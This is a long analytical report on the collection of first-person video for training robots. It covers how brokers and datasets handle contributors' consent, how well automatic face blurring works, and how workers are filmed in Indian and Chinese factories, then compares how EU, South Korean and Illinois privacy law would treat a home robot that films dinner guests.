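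Memories.ai, the start-up that sells footage to three leading AI labs, probably pays contributors much less than $20 an hour. Shao reports that the company's network recorded more than a million hours in the first month of its trial. At $20 an hour, that would have cost more than $20 million, but the company has raised only $16 million from investors. It wants 10 million hours by March 2027.

Memories.ai also makes the footage searchable. Its AI models describe what happens at each moment, so a developer can search for someone gripping a cup without watching hours of video. This could reduce the number of people who look through footage of strangers' homes. But if the descriptions mention children or medicines, anyone with access could search for those too.

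### Why a broker's promise may not bind the buyer

If Micro1 promised to delete a contributor's videos whenever she asked, it could delete its own copies, but the promise would not bind a robot maker that had already bought the videos. Micro1's contract with the robot maker might require the buyer to delete them too, but the contributor could not check because the contract is confidential, and she could not ask the buyer because she would not know its name. The buyer may also have sent the videos to a labelling contractor, or trained a model on them and licensed the model to other companies. Memories.ai's contributors face the same problem, since the company has signed non-disclosure agreements with its customers.

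The delivery company DoorDash pays couriers to film chores such as loading a dishwasher. Bloomberg Government's *DoorDash’s New Paid Gigs Turn Couriers Into AI, Robot Trainers* (2026) reports that the company uses the recordings to evaluate both its own AI models and its partners' models. Couriers who trust DoorDash may know nothing about those partners.

Brokers could solve part of the problem by keeping better records and writing deletion into their sales contracts. Adam Scraba of NVIDIA told Shao that to trust a label, developers need to trace it to the moment in the video that it describes. If a broker also recorded who made each video and who bought it, the broker could tell every buyer which clips to delete. As with Tau's deletions, deleting the clips would not change any model already trained on them.

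### Figure's Index

Figure, the humanoid maker, first tried buying data from brokers. It explains in *Introducing Index* that they could not provide enough footage of sufficient variety and quality, so it instead built an app that pays people to upload videos of everyday tasks. It tested the app for four months without publicity and announced it on 25 August 2026, according to The Rundown AI's *Figure bets on up to 100,000 GPUs to scale its humanoid AI*.

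By then, people in 108 countries had downloaded Index 264,000 times, and more than 44,000 were using it each week. They had uploaded over 16 million videos and earned $15 million, an average of about 94 cents per video. Hourly pay is hard to work out because Figure does not say how long the videos are, but it says it processes 30 minutes of uploads every second, or 43,200 hours a day. If uploads had risen steadily from zero over the four months, contributors would have sent about 2.6 million hours of video and earned roughly $6 an hour. If most of the growth came near the end, the total would be smaller and the hourly pay higher. Figure's job advertisement *Helix Data Creator* offers $30 an hour for full-time work in Los Angeles guiding robots while wearing motion sensors.

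Figure collects Index footage for its own use, so Index contributors know who gets it, and their consent is better informed than that of Micro1's contributors. Index contributors also know, at least broadly, what the footage is for, because Figure says openly that it wants to offer robots as a service and that robots will eventually do the chores people now film.

As a quality check, Figure's software compares each new clip with those it has already accepted and discards any that are too similar, so it would soon reject clips of Zeus ironing. This gives contributors who run out of new chores a reason to film more private parts of the home, or to film somewhere else. Figure welcomes recordings from workplaces, and its example is serving guests at a local café, though the guests may not want to appear. Like Shift, it also offers to send people with cameras to help with chores in customers'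 homes.

Figure describes five stages for processing the footage: filtering, fraud review, removing duplicates, balancing the mix of tasks, and labelling. It does not mention blurring faces or checking whether other people in a video agreed to appear.

Figure's general privacy policy, which took effect in January 2026, is older than Index, so contributors may have accepted different terms. Under the general policy, Figure can keep recordings of people and their surroundings for as long as its business purposes require, and can transfer them to a new owner in a merger or bankruptcy. The policy includes instructions for requesting deletion under the laws of various American states, but no comparable rights for people in other countries, where many Index contributors live. A contributor's relative can send a request without an account, but must give Figure enough information to verify that it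 has data about her, which is difficult if she appears unnamed in the background of someone else's video.

### Filming in a landlord's buildings

In September 2025, before it launched Index, Figure arranged to collect video in buildings owned by Brookfield, a large investment company that also invested in Figure. According to Figure's announcement of the partnership, Brookfield has more than 100,000 residential units, as well as offices and warehouses. Figure reported the results in *Project Go-Big*. After training only on first-person human video, its robots could find their way through cluttered rooms when told to go to the fridge.

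Figure says it collected this video "passively as people do behaviors in real Brookfield homes". That sounds like tenants going about their day, but it could also describe paid recorders walking around furnished, vacant flats. It is unclear from Figure's two announcements whether anyone lived in the homes, who wore the cameras or who gave permission.

The answer matters because Brookfield's permission would be enough for a vacant flat, where the landlord normally decides who may film, but not for an occupied one. A landlord may have a right to enter a tenant's home for repairs, but that right does not include letting another company record it. Brookfield also cannot consent for the tenant's flatmates or guests. The landlord controls lobbies and shared laundry rooms, but residents have to pass through them and cannot easily avoid a camera.

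If Brookfield asked tenants to take part, some might find it hard to refuse. A tenant may worry that saying no will count against her when her lease comes up for renewal, even if nobody intends this. Brookfield is also an investor in Figure, so it has a financial interest in her agreeing. An outside organisation could reduce the pressure by recruiting the tenants and never telling the landlord who refused. If all the flats were vacant, these concerns don't apply, and Figure could easily say so.

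### Whether good pay makes up for missing information

Many contributors have good reasons to want this work. At Zeus's rate, ten hours a week pays $150, while Nigeria's 2024 minimum wage of 70,000 naira is worth roughly $50 a month. Zeus can work when he likes, without a commute or a manager watching him. Salvador Arciga, who earns $80 for two hours in Los Angeles, told the LA Times that he has to do chores anyway. Taking this new option away to protect privacy would leave people like them poorer.

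Rogers is less optimistic and expects many people to do this work because they need the money, not because they enjoy it. That is true of most jobs and does not by itself make their consent invalid. But a contributor who relies on the income is less free to stop than Ansari suggests, especially if the broker changes its terms.

Contributors can be paid generously and still not know what they are agreeing to. They have more reason to know who buys their recordings than a tailor has to know who will wear a suit, because the recordings show the inside of their homes. A contributor might also be glad to train a robot that helps elderly people but object to training one for the army. Micro1's contributors cannot make that choice because they do not know what the projects are. A University of Maryland professor of human-centred computing told MIT Technology Review that companies should explain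 where the technology might go and how it could affect the workers in the longer term.

Brokers may not know how the footage will be used. Puneet Jindal, a co-founder of the labelling company Labellerr AI, told CNN that even robotics labs are unsure what data they will need in 12 months. A broker could still tell contributors what kinds of companies buy its footage, without naming clients, as well as rule out certain uses and ask again before selling to a new kind of buyer. Contributors' consent to being filmed is fairly solid, but their consent to later uses of the footage will remain weak until brokers take these steps.

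Some recruiters appear to avoid places with stricter rules. An advertisement on the jobs site Handshake offers $10 per approved hour to people in the United States, except those in Texas, Washington and Illinois. It gives no reason, but all three states have laws specifically about biometric data, such as scans of faces or hands. If the employer excluded these states because of those laws, it chose to give up footage from their residents rather than comply or offer everyone the same protection.

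### Relatives who share the home

Contributors mostly have to keep relatives out of their videos, and relatives who do appear are not paid. Arjun has to steer his two-year-old daughter out of the frame while he works. Sasha, a former banker in Nigeria, tiptoes around the shared yard where she hangs her laundry to avoid recording her neighbours, who watch in bewilderment. An engineering student in India folds the same clothes again and again on his balcony while his family looks on.

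Keeping relatives out of the video protects them better than blurring them afterwards, but it is inconvenient for them. To record ten hours of video a week, everyone else has to avoid the room for nearly an hour and a half a day, and at Arjun's pace it could be almost six hours. Small children will not always cooperate, and relatives who stay away may still be heard from the next room.

The money can also make it harder for a sister who dislikes the videos to object. If it helps pay the rent, objecting means asking the family to give up part of its income. She may keep quiet for that reason, and the contributor may take her silence as agreement.

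Brokers could give relatives a real choice at little cost, because a video stays on the contributor's phone until she uploads it. The app could ask each adult in the home to agree separately, then hold every video for a day before it is uploaded so that any of them could watch and delete it. The broker should pay the contributor for a video that a relative deletes, at least up to some limit, so that refusing does not cost the family money.

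## Three open datasets and the recording of people at work

Micro1's contributors do not know which companies buy their videos. People who appear in a public dataset cannot know who uses the footage either, because anyone may download it. The makers of three such datasets have described in writing what the people in them agreed to. Most of the recordings show people at work, where an employer often decides who wears a camera.

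### What the datasets contain

*World In Your Hands* (Zheng, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,045 hours of first-person recordings by the Chinese company TARS Robotics and several universities. People wore a chest-mounted camera unit and sensor gloves while they followed set procedures in hotels, laundries, supermarkets and industrial sites. For *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026), at the company Config and the South Korean university KAIST, recorded a remotely operated robot sharing a table with a person, to teach robots to hand things over, follow a pointing finger and get out of the way. The American company Hub Labs gathered the 10,124 hours in *HubEgo-100K* from people who strapped a phone to their heads while laying bricks, sewing or repairing engines. The company plans to expand the dataset to 100,000 hours.

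| | World In Your Hands | HABIT | HubEgo-100K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,045 hours | 164 hours | 10,124 hours |
| Setting | Ten types, including hotels and factories | One laboratory | Contributors' own workplaces and homes |
| People recorded | Recruited volunteers | About ten full-time employees | 12,227 paid contributors |
| Agreement | Informed consent after a briefing | Signed form that covers public release | Agreement to the training and testing of AI and robots |
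| Ethics review | Internal committee | Three internal reviewers | None reported |
| Bystanders | Only consenting people on site | Only consenting staff in the scene | Removal of segments that show their faces |
| Other privacy measures | Optional face blurring, no audio | Face blurring, no audio | Removal of children, private text and audio |
| Withdrawal | At any time, no procedure given for released copies | Removal from the makers' own copies within 14 business days | No procedure given |
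| Licence | Limits on redistribution and commercial use | CC BY 4.0 | CC BY 4.0 |

HABIT's participants received the clearest information. Before Config kept any footage of them, they signed a form explaining the five cameras, the risks and the fact that strangers would be free to copy the videos. Their consent covered identifiable faces, but Config blurred the faces anyway.

The strict bystander rule in World In Your Hands is hard to reconcile with the claim that the recordings were made "in the wild", because an ordinary supermarket has shoppers. TARS may have closed part of the shop or recorded after hours, which would protect the public well but make the footage less like a normal working day.

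Consent is a harder problem for Hub Labs, which counts 83% of its hours as workplace footage, because about a third of that footage shows trades done in homes, including clients' homes. An electrician who agrees to have his own hands recorded cannot agree on behalf of the client whose kitchen he is rewiring, and her kitchen stays in the video even if her face is removed. *HubEgo-100K* describes agreements only with the contributors.

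### Who reviewed the recordings

A university that records people for research must normally submit its plan to an ethics board. American rules for federally funded research require the board to have at least five members, including someone from outside the institution and someone who is not a scientist. Members with a conflict of interest cannot take part in the review, and the board can demand changes or refuse approval. These rules usually don't cover a company that pays for its own recordings and uses them for its own products.

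HABIT instead had an internal review by the principal investigator, a senior leader from outside the data-collection team and a data-security reviewer. They kept a signed record of six kinds of risk, from collisions with the robot to pressure on staff, and participants could take complaints to the senior leader. The review was a serious effort, but the investigator was helping to judge their own project, and no outsider could stop the project.

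Zheng and colleagues report that an internal ethics committee approved their work, but they do not name the committee's institution. Hub Labs' data apparently received no ethical review. In response to a standard question about such review, Hub Labs said that a company had collected the data and that this was not an institutional human-subjects study.

A university board would not have dealt with every concern, because the American rules tell boards not to consider the long-range effects of applying what the research discovers. A board could object to the risk of a headset overheating, but not to the risk that a robot will later replace the wearer at work.

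### Why withdrawal fails after release

Before Song and colleagues published HABIT, a participant who changed her mind could have every video of herself deleted, including backups. They now promise to remove her episodes from the copies they control, leave those episodes out of future releases and stop training on them. They cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded, and they warn participants of this in the consent form.

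Suppose a university downloads the dataset in its first week, a start-up copies it from the university, and a student posts a smaller version with new labels. None of them would receive the participant's request. The CC BY 4.0 licence allows all this copying, and the makers cannot revoke it for users who keep to its terms. The licence does not cover privacy rights, so she might still have a claim against each user under data protection law, but she would have to find them first.

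Hub Labs can reach its users more easily, because anyone who wants the data has to fill in a form with their name and organisation. It could write to all of them whenever a contributor withdrew. Finding that person's clips would be easy, because each contributor has a fixed pseudonym in the dataset. But Hub Labs doesn't describe a procedure for doing this. Its documentation follows a published template of questions for dataset makers but omits the one about whether people can revoke their consent. The paper opens with a mosaic of frames from 1,150 contributors' recordings, which will remain in every saved copy of the paper.

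Dataset makers could avoid much of this by keeping the videos on their own servers and letting researchers train models there. That would be less convenient and more expensive than a download, but researchers would have no copies left after a clip was deleted.

### How automatic blurring works

Because nobody can recall published footage, a great deal depends on what the makers hide beforehand. Automatic blurring has three steps:

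1. **Detect.** A neural network searches each frame for faces, draws a box around each candidate and gives it a confidence score. The software keeps the boxes that score above a threshold.
2. **Track.** The software links boxes in successive frames that seem to show the same person, and fills short gaps. If it finds a face in frames 100 and 103, it can estimate where the face was in frames 101 and 102.
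3. **Mask.** The software blurs, pixelates or covers everything inside the box. A solid block is safest, since a light blur can leave enough detail to recognise someone.

Even a good detector misses many frames. A minute of video at 30 frames a second contains 1,800 frames. If a colleague's face is visible throughout and the detector finds it 99% of the time, the expected number of missed frames is:

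1,800 × (1 − 0.99) = 18

A viewer needs only one clear frame to recognise the colleague. If misses were independent, a detector that catches the face in 99% of frames would have about a one in 70 million chance of catching it in all 1,800 (0.99^1,800). To expect less than one missed frame in an hour of video, a company would need a detector that misses fewer than one frame in 108,000.

Tracking repairs isolated misses, but misses tend to happen in consecutive frames. If the detector misses the colleague's face because she turns her head or steps into a dark corner, it will probably miss it in the next frame too. Eighteen misses in a row would leave her face uncovered for 0.6 seconds. The tracker can often fill that gap if the detector finds her again afterwards, but not if she has left the room.

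Hub Labs cuts footage out instead of blurring it. Its AI models check one frame every two to six seconds for children, other people's faces and private text such as documents and screens. If a child is flagged in even one frame, Hub Labs makes a cut with a five-second margin. For faces and text, it cuts any run of two or more flagged frames, and withholds the whole segment if it contains a single flagged frame. When this works, it is stricter than blurring because it also removes the person's body. But someone in view for a second and a half has a 25% chance of appearing in a checked frame if the checks are six seconds apart, and a 75% chance if they are two seconds apart. Anyone the models miss appears in the dataset unblurred.

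A detector may also miss faces in an oven door, a shop window or a video call on a laptop. Hub Labs' models detect other people's faces, so they might miss a hairdresser's own reflection in the salon mirror.

### Recognising someone without a face

Even perfect face blurring would not make people anonymous. HABIT keeps body shape, clothing and posture because the robots need them, and anyone who knows the ten or so participants could probably tell most of them apart. None of the three datasets includes sound, so people can't be identified by their voices.

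Rooms are a particular privacy risk in HubEgo-100K because someone who recognises one workshop can use the contributor's pseudonym to find all of that person's other clips, with the date and time of day of each. The way a camera moves can also identify its wearer. Hoshen and Peleg (2016), in *An Egocentric Look at Video Photographer Identity*, could tell wearers apart from a few seconds of video taken while they walked. Along with the video, Hub Labs publishes the phone's motion-sensor readings, which record this movement.

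Zheng and colleagues use a licence that forbids re-identification, face recognition and surveillance. This gives them grounds to act against a user they catch breaking the licence, but they are unlikely to notice someone who does so privately.

### Whether blurring harms robot learning

A company might hesitate to blur faces in its footage if that made its robots worse. Song and colleagues tested whether it does by training Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model on recordings of six tasks, once with the original faces and once with blurred ones. The robot attempted each task 20 times with each version of the model. It succeeded in 91 of 120 attempts with the version trained on original footage and 95 with the one trained on blurred footage, and the results differed by at most one attempt on each task.

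The small advantage for blurring is probably due to chance. With 120 attempts on each side, a large loss from blurring is unlikely, but a loss of a few percentage points is still possible. The test also covered only faces, in one laboratory, on tasks where the robot had to follow arms and gestures. A robot that needs to notice where someone is looking might do worse with blurred faces.

Still, this is the best evidence available, and it suggests that companies can err on the side of blurring too much. They could lower the detector's threshold to catch more faces, even though it would sometimes blur a clock or a dinner plate too. The evidence also weakens any argument that home robots need recognisable faces in their training data.

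### Consent to an employer

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, issued guidelines on consent in 2020. It considers employees unlikely to be able to refuse an employer's request, such as one for camera monitoring at work, without fearing the consequences. It accepts their consent only in exceptional cases, where refusing has no adverse consequences at all. In one of its examples, a film crew wants to record part of an office, and employees who don't want to appear get an equivalent desk elsewhere until filming ends.

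HABIT comes closer to meeting this exception than most workplace recording does. Participants had a written guarantee that refusing or withdrawing would not affect their jobs or appraisals. But they were recruited and trained as data-collection staff, so it is unclear what work they would do if they refused to appear on camera. A comparable alternative might be a job operating the robot from behind the cameras, at the same pay.

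The board's standard would be harder to meet in a factory. A worker who refuses a head camera may be the only person on the line without one, so her supervisor will know she refused. A bonus like the one at Zhang Li's sewing factory adds to the pressure to agree. A European employer that cannot rely on consent needs another legal ground, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the workers' interests and rights. Such an interest would be difficult to show for footage the employer plans to sell.

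### Organised collection in China

Some Chinese programmes avoid these problems by building places to record in. Local governments have set up dozens of robot training centres, according to SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human 'cyber laborers' to train humanoid robots* (2026). At one of them, hundreds of young workers spend their days in virtual-reality headsets and exoskeletons. A centre in Beijing covers 10,000 square metres and reproduces 16 settings at full size, including homes and elderly care, according to the Beijing government's *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025). The work may be tedious, but the workers took a job making recordings, and the replica homes have no residents who could be recorded.

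Companies also want recordings from workplaces. JD.com is working with the local government of Suqian, its founder's home city, on a programme that it hopes will involve 600,000 people, including 100,000 of its own employees. Rest of World reports that the programme has recruited workers at a kiwifruit farm and an elderly care centre to wear head cameras. The carer's camera may record residents being fed or washed, some of whom may have dementia and be unable to consent.

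Two data suppliers in Guangdong told Rest of World that they were working with dozens of electronics and packaging factories, where workers wear head cameras and wrist sensors. One supplier, Carson Lin, pays for the data and tells factory owners that trained robots will one day work in their factories. Some owners are reluctant because the equipment might slow their workers down. Owners can refuse or bargain over the price. Their workers have less power to do either, and the owner presumably decides how much of the payment they get.

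Other companies recruit collectors through social media for about 20 yuan ($3) an hour, according to The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data*. The collectors wear sensors in factories, supermarkets and homes. They know when they take the work that it involves recording, but other customers in the supermarkets have not chosen to take part.

### Two garment factories near Delhi

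In April 2026, a video of Indian garment workers with cameras on their heads spread widely online. An OECD incident-register entry, *Viral Videos of Indian Factory Workers Wearing Cameras Spark AI Automation Fears* (2026), recorded concerns about consent and job losses but no actual harm. Scroll's *How big tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers* traced the video to a factory in Gurugram owned by the clothing manufacturer Pearl Global. The cameras came from Egolab, a start-up founded in January 2026 by two teenagers and bought in March by the American company Build AI.

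Egolab told manufacturers that workers opted in voluntarily and could withdraw at any time. But workers at Pearl Global told Scroll that nobody had asked for their consent, orally or in writing, and that the camera team claimed to be finding out how they spent their shifts. The Wire's *Told to train AI models Indian workers fought back*, first published by openDemocracy, draws on interviews with 20 workers at Pearl Global and an unrelated factory, Pearl Apparel. Human resources staff at Pearl Apparel said the cameras would show clients the quality of the work and lead to pay rises. One of its managers admitted that senior management had not told human resources what the cameras were for, so the staff could hardly have obtained informed consent.

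A tailor named Ankush Yadav and his friends opened the cameras, put the memory cards in their phones and found that the recordings included everything they said. Egolab claimed to blur faces and mute voices before passing footage on, but its staff could still listen to the originals. The team also noted each camera's serial number beside the wearer's factory ID, which linked the original footage to individual workers.

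In return for access, Egolab offered employers a free report on their workers' productivity. A sample report put idle time at 2.2 hours a day and the cost at about 33,000 rupees a day. It also described workers gathering near the wearer of "CAM 02" between 2:00 and 3:30 p.m. The footage a worker recorded for training robots could therefore also give her employer evidence against her and her colleagues.

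The employment exception in India's data protection law might cover the productivity report, but Pasi (2026), in *Egocentric Data Collection and India's Governance Gap*, argues that it would not cover selling the footage to AI companies. The danger is that a camera introduced to measure productivity also makes it easy to sell the footage.

Egolab's head of business operations told Scroll that the company "took consent to use the device and we did it in our own way", but did not elaborate. The workers' accounts come from a few people, most of them anonymous. But two news organisations heard similar accounts, and his answer does little to contradict them.

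The workers withdrew by taking the cameras off, switching them off, or leaving them off after going to the toilet. A manager at Pearl Apparel said that nobody wore the camera for all eight hours. Some workers complained of headaches and of batteries heating up against their temples. The recording stopped after two weeks. It coincided with strikes over pay, so the workers' resistance to the cameras may not have been the only reason it stopped. Stopping did not affect the footage Egolab had already collected.

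In December 2025, before it bought Egolab, Build AI published about 100,000 hours of video of manual labour under the same irrevocable licence that Reka used. It reports an average of about seven hours per worker, which implies roughly 14,000 workers. The company could also publish the Delhi footage under that licence, although workers there say they never agreed to be recorded.

The practice extends beyond these two factories. DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports that thousands of Indian factory workers wear cameras. Ohio State University's *IPR affiliate Madhumita Dutta quoted in The Guardian* (2026), a note about the Guardian's reporting, describes workers who had to film themselves for no extra pay.

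### Whether workplaces are easier to govern

There is a good case that recording is easier to govern at work than at home. An employer controls the premises and knows who is on shift, so it can brief everyone in advance, keep the cameras to one area, ban them from toilets and break rooms, and stop recording when a visitor arrives. A householder can't manage recording as reliably when there are children or unexpected guests. It is also easier for a labour inspector to visit one factory than a thousand homes.

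This is persuasive for bystanders, at least in places closed to the public, but much less so for workers, because an employer with enough control to inform everyone can also penalize them for refusing. The Delhi factories could easily have told every worker what the cameras were for, but they gave a different explanation, and supervisors pressed workers to keep the cameras on.

Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, a research organisation in Bengaluru, argues that workers need collective data rights because robots trained on their skills would affect them as a group. German law offers a partial model. Where employees have elected a works council, an employer needs its agreement, or a ruling from an arbitration panel, before introducing equipment that can monitor their behaviour or performance. A council could insist that workers know who buys the footage, and could rule out productivity scores.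 Each worker would still need the right to refuse the camera and do equivalent work without it, since a majority should not be able to consent for everyone. Few Indian factory workers could bargain like this now. The Wire reports that fewer than 20% have even a written contract.

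## Guests and children: the law in the EU, South Korea and Illinois

An employer can brief everyone on a shift before the cameras start, but hosts seldom brief their guests, so guests depend more on the law. Suppose a home robot clears the table at a dinner party and sends video and sound to its maker, which trains its model on them. The host accepted the maker's terms when she bought the robot, but her guests did not. One guest takes two pills with her meal, and another, a schoolfriend of the host's daughter, is seven and came without a parent.

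If a home robot records a dinner guest in Berlin, its maker needs a legal ground for using the video and has to tell the guest about it. The general rules in Seoul are similar, but South Korea's special rules for moving cameras do not apply inside a private home. In Chicago, the maker can do almost anything with the pictures as long as it does not scan anyone's face.

### Berlin: why the host is exempt and the maker is not

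The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to people who handle personal data purely for personal or household purposes, so a host can photograph her friends at dinner without needing a legal ground. The leading case on the limits of this exemption concerns František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner. After attackers broke his windows several times, he installed a camera that recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. The police used the video to identify two suspects, one of whom argued that Ryneš had recorded him illegally.

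In *František Ryneš v Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that video is personal data if it makes a person identifiable (Woods, 2014, *Bringing data protection home*). It also held that the household exemption does not cover a camera that films even part of a public space. According to the court's press release, *The Data Protection Directive applies to a video recording* (2014), Ryneš could still defend the recording on other grounds, because the law allowed for his interest in protecting his family and property. The judgment interpreted an older directive, but the GDPR contains the same exemption.

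At dinner, the robot films only the inside of the flat, so the household exemption probably covers the host. It would not cover her if the robot kept recording while it took the rubbish down to the street. It is also unclear whether the exemption would cover her if she chose to share data with the robot's maker. In 2019 the court held that the operator of a website with a Facebook "Like" button shares responsibility for sending visitors' data to Facebook, and a host who switches on data sharing does something similar.

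The maker cannot use the household exemption, because training a commercial product is not a household activity. According to the GDPR's preamble, the regulation applies to companies that provide the means for household recording. The maker is the controller because it decides why to keep the video and how to use it. The same is true of a Californian company that sells robots to people in the EU.

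### Whether the maker needs the guest's consent

Consent is one of six legal grounds for processing personal data under the GDPR. A robot maker that has never met the guest would probably rely on another ground, its legitimate interests, and would have to pass a three-step test to do so.

The company must first have a lawful interest that it can state clearly. This requirement is easy to meet. In a 2024 case about a Dutch tennis association that sold its members' details to sponsors, the Court of Justice accepted that a commercial interest can be legitimate, and improving a household robot is at least as acceptable a purpose as selling advertising.

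The maker must then show that it needs the guest's data because no less intrusive method would work about as well. In the tennis case, the court noted that the association could have asked its members first. The robot's maker could also ask, or it could discard recordings made while visitors are present. Physical Intelligence got its results with data from a limited number of homes, and Song and colleagues got theirs with blurred faces, so the maker would struggle to explain why it needs this guest's face. It has a better case for using recordings of her hands and the plate she passes to the robot.

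Finally, the maker's interest must outweigh the guest's interests and rights. Her reasonable expectations matter a great deal, and few people expect a recording of a dinner to become training data. The GDPR also gives special weight to children's interests, so the schoolfriend's case is stronger than the guest's. If the maker asked for consent instead, it would need to ask his parents, and the host could not consent on their behalf.

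In its defence, the maker could cite a German ruling from May 2025. The Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram, and accepted that the company could rely on legitimate interests. But those posts were public, Meta had announced its plan, and users could object beforehand. The dinner conversation is private, and the guest knows nothing about the training. The maker would probably fail the test if it used unblurred video of her. It might pass if it blurred people thoroughly, told them about the recording and waited for objections before training.

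The pills raise a further problem because the GDPR restricts the use of health data more tightly, and a company cannot rely on legitimate interests alone. Whether that restriction applies here is debatable. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on video, footage of someone in a wheelchair is not automatically health data, but it becomes health data if a company uses it to work out something about the person's health. A company training a robot to clear plates could argue that it has no interest in the pills, but that would be harder to argue if its labelling software labelled the clip "woman takes medication".

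### Telling the guest and letting her object

Under the GDPR, a company that collects data directly from someone has to inform them at the time, while one that gets the data from another source usually has up to a month. A December 2025 ruling makes it difficult for a robot's maker to claim the longer deadline for guests by treating the host as its source. The Court of Justice held that Stockholm's public transport operator was collecting data directly from the passengers it filmed with ticket inspectors' body cameras. The court reasoned that if companies could wait to inform people, they could film them secretly. The same reasoning seems to apply to a robot's cameras.

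The maker can give the information in two layers, with the most important points on a sign and the rest online. Nobody from the company is at the dinner, so the sign has to be on the robot or the host has to tell her guests. A clause in the terms of sale requiring her to do so would be of little use if she forgets. The robot could announce the recording when it encounters someone new, which might be awkward at a dinner party but would inform the guest directly.

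The guest can also object to the training, and the maker must tell her about this right clearly and separately from other information. She has to give reasons based on her own situation, and medical privacy would be a good reason. The maker must then stop using her data unless it can show compelling grounds that override hers. As with Tau, she would probably have to supply the address and date of the recording.

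ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls the right to object largely theoretical once a company has trained a model on the data. Regulators can sometimes act against a model trained on unlawful data, but the guest can hardly count on that. She would do better to object the next morning, which she can do only if somebody has told her about the recording.

Recording sound may be a bigger legal risk than recording images. German criminal law forbids recording a private conversation without permission, whatever the purpose.

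### How far the Digital Omnibus has got

These protections may become weaker. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It would add an article to the GDPR stating that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI. The member states opposed the article in a compromise text from April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but on 21 October they agreed on a negotiating position that includes it.

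The Digital Omnibus is not yet law, so the guest in Berlin keeps her existing rights for now. Negotiations on the final text can start only when the European Parliament has agreed on its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to agree in February. It could take longer, since Parliament's political groups were still far apart in October (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*).

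Commentators disagree about how much the change would affect the guest. The Austrian privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the law would automatically assume that an AI company's interests override everyone else's, including those of people who have never been its customers. The guest is one of those people. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reads the text as less drastic. He points out that the new article refers to the existing ground of legitimate interests, which already contains the balancing test, and that people could still object. His reading seems closer to the wording. It would still require the maker to weigh its interests against the guest's, but a court could no longer rule against the maker simply because it thought AI training can never be a legitimate interest. Companies would probably argue for the reading that noyb fears.

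The proposal would also relax the rules on health data. A company still could not deliberately collect such data for training, but its training set could contain some by accident. If the company found the clip of the pills, it would have to delete the clip. If that was technically impossible, it would have to keep the information out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. A robot maker could easily do this with a model that outputs only arm movements, which are unlikely to reveal anyone's medication. It would be harder with a model such as GR00T 2, which also predicts camera images.

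Another new article covers pseudonymised data, from which a company has removed names and other direct identifiers. Such data would not count as personal for a buyer who cannot identify the people in it. If the video of the dinner were blurred, the guest might therefore keep her rights over the maker's copy but not over a lab's, as under India's law.

Accounts also differ on how Germany voted. Rudl reports that it voted against the package, together with Austria and Estonia, while noyb lists it among the supporters. Both may be right, because according to Cornelißen the German government objected mainly to weak protection for trade secrets. Its vote therefore does not show that it opposed AI training on data like the guest's.

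### Seoul: rules for cameras that move

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act covers a similar situation. Since September 2023, it has included rules for moving cameras, including those worn, carried or mounted on vehicles, drones or robots. A company using one to film people in a public place must either have one of the Act's ordinary legal grounds, such as consent, or make the filming obvious and leave out anyone who refuses. In the second case, the filming must also stay within reasonable limits and not unfairly harm people's rights.

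The company has to use a light, sound, sign, written notice, announcement or something similar to signal that it is filming. If none of these would work, as with a drone high above a park, the company can publish the information on a website run by the regulator. The Act also bans filming inside places such as public baths, toilets and changing rooms, except in emergencies.

But the rules for moving cameras apply only in public places. If the robot carries shopping home along a street in Seoul, its maker has to warn the strangers it passes, even though they are filmed for only two seconds and expect less privacy there than in a home. The rules don't require a light or sound to alert a guest whom the robot films for two hours in a private dining room.

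Inside the home, the rest of the Act still applies to the maker, but not to a host who records for private purposes. The maker can ask for consent or rely on its legitimate interests, but Korean law requires those interests to clearly outweigh the guest's rights, which is a stricter test than the European one, at least on paper. A parent or other legal representative must consent for a child under 14. A guest who learns of the recording can ask the maker to delete it or stop using it.

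South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission has let some developers of self-driving cars and delivery robots train on unblurred video under temporary exemptions known as a regulatory sandbox. The developers argued that blurring hides details their systems need, such as which way a pedestrian is looking. The conditions include keeping the video in a secure environment, not trying to identify anyone and deleting the video afterwards.

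A home-robot maker could make the same argument, since a robot handing someone a cup of hot tea should detect whether that person is looking. But the Commission should be slower to accept it. A car needs to recognise unfamiliar pedestrians, and nobody can collect their consent at a crossing. A home robot could be trained to detect gaze using recordings of paid volunteers, and its maker could ask a household's regular visitors for permission.

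### Chicago: faces and voices

Illinois has no general data protection law like Europe's or Korea's, and most of its protection for the guest depends on what the maker does with the recording. The Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 applies to fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the face, hand, retina or iris. It excludes photographs, and ordinary video of the guest eating does not count as a scan. Before collecting data the Act covers, a company must tell people in writing why it is collecting the data and for how long, and get a written release from them. The company cannot sell the data.

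A face template, by contrast, is a list of numbers that software makes by measuring the features of a face, so that it can compare that face with others. If the robot makes one to learn who is at the table, the Act probably applies, even if the guest has no account with the maker. In 2017, a federal court in Chicago let a similar case against the photo service Shutterfly go ahead. A man who had never used Shutterfly said the company had made a template of his face from a picture someone else uploaded.

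In 2024, however, a federal appeals court in California dismissed a non-user's claim against Facebook because the numbers the company had briefly computed from his face could not identify him. By the same logic, software that only finds a face in order to blur it should be safe from such claims. Software that recognises family members and treats everyone else as a guest is a harder case, because it may have to measure a guest's face to check whether it matches a family member's.

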